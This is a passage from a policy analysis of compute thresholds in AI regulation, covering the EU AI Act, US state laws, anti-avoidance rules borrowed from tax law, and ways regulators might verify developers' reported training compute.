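B's total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, so B would have the systemic-risk duties even though it used less than a third as much compute as A. If company C then added 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, its total would be 1.58 × 10^25 and it would have the duties too. A small firm that added 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be exempt, because it added less than the minimum of 5 × 10^23. The minimum avoids the harshest result of the Commission's abandoned draft rule, but ten unrelated firms could each add 4 × 10^23 FLOP without any of them taking responsibility for the total.

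The third clause would burden B even if B had only trained the model to use Estonian. The law could require B to assess only its own changes, although that works poorly if nobody has assessed A's original model. B also needs to know how much compute A used. The open-source exemption currently spares A from documenting this, so the law would have to make every provider publish its total. This would take almost no extra work for a developer that has already counted its compute.

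The fourth clause adds a second measure:

*The duties apply if a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if it performs as well as a typical model above that threshold in tests chosen by the regulator.*

A distilled student with a low compute total would still have the duties if it was strong enough, whoever trained its teacher. The clause is much less useful for A and B. The difference in compute between their models corresponds to about 0.05 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, which a set of tests could easily miss, so the regulator might find that both models qualified, or neither. A start-up with a very efficient method would also take on duties meant for much larger companies, even if its model was harmless. To limit the testing, the clause could apply only above 10^24 FLOP.

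A developer that wants to avoid the duties has to stay below both measures if the clause joins them with "or", but below only one if it joins them with "and". New York's original bill joined its compute and cost tests with "and", so cheaper chips could have taken a model outside the definition without any change to its training. Transformer supports triggers that combine compute with cost or comparable ability, though it calls the comparison with other models' ability "a bit of a fudge".

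### Smaller steps in duties

Drafters can also make each threshold less expensive to cross by spreading the duties over several. On the earlier figures, a compliance cost of €1 million would lead a developer to shrink a planned run of up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The law could instead divide the same duties into four steps of €250,000 each, at 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Only developers planning runs less than about 10% above the first step would then gain by shrinking them. At the last step, the figure falls below 4% because training costs far more.

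A developer now has four thresholds to avoid instead of one, but it changes its model less when it avoids one of them. Japan's experience with smaller weight steps for cars suggests that this reduces gaming but doesn't end it. The drawback is that a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has only a quarter of the duties, and danger may not grow in such even steps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could barely add or subtract until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

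Developers have less reason to stay below a compute threshold if test results decide the safeguards, as Heim and Koessler propose. Crossing the threshold then brings only notification, testing and perhaps some temporary precautions. However, developers have more reason to make the model look weak in tests, so the regulator needs access to the model and not just a report of its scores.

The EU could divide the relief for openness in the same way. A developer now gets all of it by publishing the weights and a few instructions under a suitable licence. The law could instead waive each duty only when the developer publishes the information that makes the duty unnecessary:

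| What the developer publishes | Duty it replaces |
|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and usage instructions | Informing businesses that build on the model |
| Training code, compute total and test results | Keeping technical documentation for the AI Office |
| The complete training data | Publishing a summary of the data |

Relief from documentation rules could cover only what a developer publishes. A developer that published only weights would still have to document its training, which outsiders can't reconstruct from the weights, and calling the model "open source" would bring no extra relief. Someone would have to check that the published code and data were what the developer used. A hospital that couldn't release patient records would lose part of the relief through no fault of its own, but it would only have to write the same summary as everyone else.

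### Fixed, scheduled and relative thresholds

Even a carefully drafted threshold becomes outdated. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the fixed thresholds and how many will fall within a factor of ten of the largest model trained so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP, all models to date | Above 10^26 FLOP, all models to date | Within ten times of the largest, new models that year |
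|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median forecast for the number of models covered by the EU's threshold rises by 48 between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, about three times as many as a relative threshold would cover that year. The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023 and counts models that may never reach the EU market. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests that the figures in the middle column may be too high.

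A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but developers cannot know in advance whether it will apply to them. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator resets the threshold every three months. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 6 × 10^25 would expect to have duties, but if a rival first released a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the company would have none, even though its model would be just as dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers usually keep secret.

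Whether a threshold should move with the frontier depends on what makes a model risky. If the main danger is unfamiliar abilities, which appear first in the largest models, the threshold should move with the frontier. If the main danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should keep covering models with that ability even after more advanced models appear.

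A scheduled threshold would set each year's figure in advance, so developers could plan for it. But legislators would have to decide whether it should rise or fall, and Heim and Koessler find reasons for both. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years to keep covering models of the same ability. If the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep pace, almost 600 times the falling schedule's figure. A rising schedule would also reward developers for delaying a release until the next increase.

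A fixed threshold with a compulsory review is less elegant than the alternatives but easier to correct. The EU can already revise its threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A law could require the regulator to decide every year whether to change the threshold and to publish its decision with reasons, even if it changes nothing.

### 10^25 or 10^26?

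Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU's threshold single out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close scrutiny. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that this would require a threshold slightly above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and above 10^27 FLOP two years later. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover several times that many models.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, nevertheless uses the lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and combines it with a test of developer size. The duties would apply only to developers that train models above this threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

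The two positions differ less than their thresholds do, because Erben and colleagues limit the number of models covered, while Anthropic limits how many companies are. Once a company is covered, the lower threshold makes it harder to keep a strong model just outside the rules. It would probably cover many of Anthropic's models that used less than 10^26 FLOP. Modest models would add limited work, because the company would need a new system card only for a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

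David Sacks objected to a 10^25 compute cutoff on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that the cutoff was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could easily afford. This is a reasonable objection to a threshold based on compute alone, since compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's budget.

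This objection is much weaker against the June proposal. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would have none of the duties, even if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A young company with little revenue would still be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, but a company with that budget can afford to test its models.

The size test that protects start-ups also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, as dangerous models come to need less compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large companies, but they think it might be reasonable to also cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. They would draft such a rule cautiously, because experts still disagree about which abilities those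 are and what would count as evidence of them.

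## What can catch arrangements that the text misses?

The European Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, and it doesn't have to prove that the developer was avoiding the threshold. California, New York and Illinois do not appear to have given any regulator this power. Another remedy, used in tax law, is a general rule against artificial arrangements, but it depends on evidence of motive that an AI regulator would struggle to get.

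### Precise rules and broad standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule covers before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides what a standard covers afterwards, as with a ban on dangerous driving. A rule takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so it is the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

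By that reasoning, the case for a compute threshold is weaker than the case for a speed limit, because a speed limit covers millions of drivers while the threshold covers dozens of models, which developers train in very different ways. But a developer commits tens of millions of euros before it knows what a model can do, so it gains a lot from knowing its duties in advance.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan's *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) describes how companies can respond to precise rules with "creative compliance", obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. British companies, for example, kept debts off their balance sheets by placing them in businesses that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary.

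A broad standard deters more of these arrangements, but it leaves honest companies unsure what they may do. McBarnet and Whelan also doubted that standards stay broad, because companies press for guidance and the guidance becomes new rules. Something similar happened with the AI Act, which refers only to "cumulative" compute. The Commission's guidelines then listed what that includes and excludes, and a developer can plan around the list.

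### The Commission's power to designate

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
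- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- test results, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks;
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

None of these criteria concerns the developer's motive. If a student model performed as well as the leading models, the Commission could designate it without working out how much compute went into its teacher or why the developer never sold the teacher.

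Designation is less useful for a model that is only slightly below the threshold. The European Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may be well behind the leaders by now, in which case the Commission could designate it only for its reach. The Act still presumes that a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, even if it is just as far behind.

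| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Designated below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, alone or after an alert |
| Who must produce the evidence | The provider, to show that the model is not among the most advanced | The Commission, using Annex XIII |
| When the duties begin | When the model meets the legal test | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
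| How the provider can object | With arguments in its notification | By requesting a reassessment after six months |

Crossing the threshold therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The provider can submit benchmark results or forecasts, but this evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also gives weight to how far the model exceeds the threshold. It doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage.

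A provider that asks for a reassessment of a designation needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It can ask again six months after each refusal. If it thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, it would have to challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

Designation is a weaker deterrent because a developer that lawfully stays below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties in the months before the Commission's decision, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in a year. The Commission has not publicly confirmed any designation, so nobody outside it knows how long one would take.

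### What American regulators can do

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the Legislature, but it cannot itself bring a model under the law. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest.

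The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's latest models at the time as an example of what the threshold misses. They fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (get to ignore their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't by itself show that a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

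Davis Wright Tremaine says New York's financial regulator has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The regulator could probably use this authority to specify how developers should count operations. But the legislature put the 10^26 threshold in the statute, so a rule that covered models below it could be challenged in court.

Relying on legislators to update a definition would be riskier at the federal level. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees it needs to change. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and developers a law covers.

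### How tax law deals with artificial arrangements

Tax authorities have long dealt with taxpayers who comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Under the United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, the tax authority must show that gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The taxpayer therefore wins if reasonable people could disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable.

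Before using the rule, the authority must consult an independent panel. The panel has sided with the authority in almost every published opinion, often on schemes that paid staff in gold or through loans to avoid payroll taxes. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose have also risked a penalty of 60% of the tax. The UK's losses to tax avoidance have fallen since the rule began, but Parliament passed several other measures in the same period, so the rule's effect is unclear.

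American courts developed a similar test, called economic substance, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. A transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails either part, the taxpayer loses the benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the transaction.

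Judges can disagree even about the effect of a transaction. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought about $888 million of Royal Dutch shares just before a dividend and sold them about an hour later. It lost $20.7 million on the shares and received $22.5 million in dividends, from which the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million in tax. Compaq then claimed a US tax credit for the Dutch tax.

The Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost, found a loss of $1.5 million and rejected the claim. In 2001 an appeals court left the Dutch tax out, found a profit of $1.9 million and allowed the claim. Even under the broad standard, the courts disagreed about what to count, much as people do about training compute.

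The EU has its own principle against abuse of law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had collected export subsidies on potato products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The Court of Justice held that an arrangement is abusive only if it defeats the purpose of the rule despite formal compliance and the company created the conditions artificially to gain an advantage. In a later case on value-added tax, the court added that authorities may take the advantage away but need a clear legal basis to impose a penalty. It is unclear whether the principle applies to a developer that stays below a compute threshold.

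### Applying such a rule to an unreleased teacher

An anti-avoidance clause for AI might read:

*If a developer arranges the training or release of a model mainly to avoid the systemic-risk duties, and the arrangement has no substantial technical or commercial benefit, the regulator may apply the duties as if the developer had not made it.*

In the earlier example, a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it off the market and sells a student model with a counted total of 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student needs about a seventh as much compute to generate each token. That is a substantial commercial benefit, so the clause would not cover the distillation itself, and the regulator would have to challenge the decision not to sell the teacher.

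Like a prosecutor in a structuring case, the regulator would need evidence of purpose. It could look for:

- planning papers that compare releasing the teacher with withholding it;
- sales forecasts, or customers whom the developer turned away;
- messages between engineers and lawyers about the threshold, where legal privilege doesn't protect them;
- computing logs that show whether the teacher did anything except train the student.

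If the developer had signed up customers for the teacher model and cancelled their contracts a week after its lawyers described the systemic-risk duties, the timing would be good evidence of motive. But the developer could reply that it also had doubts about the teacher's safety, and regulators don't want to force risky models onto the market. Regulators would need better evidence than suspicious timing to overcome that reply.

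The clause would work better against arrangements that change only a model's legal status. If one subsidiary trains a model to just below the threshold and passes the weights to a sister company that finishes the same planned run, the transfer has no technical purpose. Even in that case, a specific clause on companies under common control would be easier to apply. A general clause would add more in the American states than in the EU, where it would add little because the Commission can designate a strong student model without proving motive.

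### Checking the reported total

A regulator can't designate a model or challenge an arrangement that it hasn't noticed. Erben and colleagues propose several ways to check what developers report, starting with comparing the hardware and architecture estimates. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator could use the comparison to catch gross under-reporting but not a total that is 20% too low.

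Energy use gives a third estimate of training compute. Suppose a training run used 10 gigawatt-hours and each H100 chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. That is about 7.1 million chip-hours, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A developer that reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to explain the other half. Failed experiments run on the same chips might account for it, since the Commission doesn't count them.

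Regulators could also investigate models that are unusually strong for their reported compute. On Ho and colleagues' ability score, a model reported to have used 5 × 10^24 FLOP that performs like others of its generation trained with 5 × 10^25 would score about 0.39 points higher than expected. This check would flag some distilled models as well as false compute totals, but it would also flag models from developers with better methods. It would miss a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP reported as 9.9 × 10^24, because the difference changes the expected score by only 0.03 points.

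With cloud companies' billing and performance records, the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's word. The records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because customers use the same chips for other work. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation. Many of the methods that Erben and colleagues discuss for finding undeclared training runs would need it too. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to support their own totals. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could probably detect developers that split or modify their computing work to avoid regulation.

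Employees can reveal what the records don't show, including motive. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. The directive protects people who report acts that are unlawful or that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules, so an engineer who reported a lawful but artificial arrangement might be protected. California's frontier AI law is narrower, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. Because the law protects staff responsible for safety risks, it may not cover the engineer or accountant who knows the compute total.

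### Outside auditors

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California, *Trust but Verify* by Scott Singer and colleagues, recommends that government bodies verify what companies claim about their risks and safeguards. It also urges the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These steps would improve oversight of companies the law already covers but would do less about models outside the law's definitions.

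California has begun to build an auditing profession. In 2026 it adopted what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, Moses notes that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and the other requires auditors to register from 2029. The Assure Act, a bill announced in December, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and cover more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

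It is uncertain how accurate an audit could be. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work, publish a summary every two weeks and let an outside auditor check it. They think the basic version is too easy to defeat, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

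That figure concerns how a company divides its compute between research, customers and other uses, not one model's training total, and nobody has tested it on a company that was trying to cheat. If auditors could measure training totals equally well, far fewer models would be in doubt than under the Commission's 30% margin. The proposed logs would also record whether a model's output feeds into training, which a regulator would need to know to trace a student model back to its teacher.

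### What broad powers cost

A regulator allowed to look beyond a numerical threshold can also misuse that discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related proposal, in which the government would judge each company's risk, as ideal if well run but "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because risk assessment is subjective. An official could designate a disfavoured company's model and overlook a similar one. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals reduce that danger but slow decisions down.

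Honest developers also lose some certainty about whether the rules will apply to them. A start-up that trains an unusually good model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure whether the Commission will designate it, so it may have to budget for evaluations it never needs. The regulator could offer rulings before training, but without test results these would have to rely on forecasts, and they would have to lapse if the model turned out stronger than expected.

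Verification also exposes trade secrets to more people. Checking a compute total can require knowing the number of parameters, the amount of data and the layout of the computing cluster. Dean and Larsen's logs would include code and datasets as well, which could reveal much of a company's research programme to a rival. Officials and auditors would need strict confidentiality duties and good security.

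Staffing may be the tightest limit on catching these arrangements. Erben and colleagues favour a permanent expert team over occasional reviews, but acknowledge that this takes substantial institutional capacity. A small team could use the performance check to choose its cases. If it screened 200 models a year and investigated the 5% that most exceeded expectations, it would run ten investigations. Some of these would probably involve start-ups that had simply found a better way to train a model.
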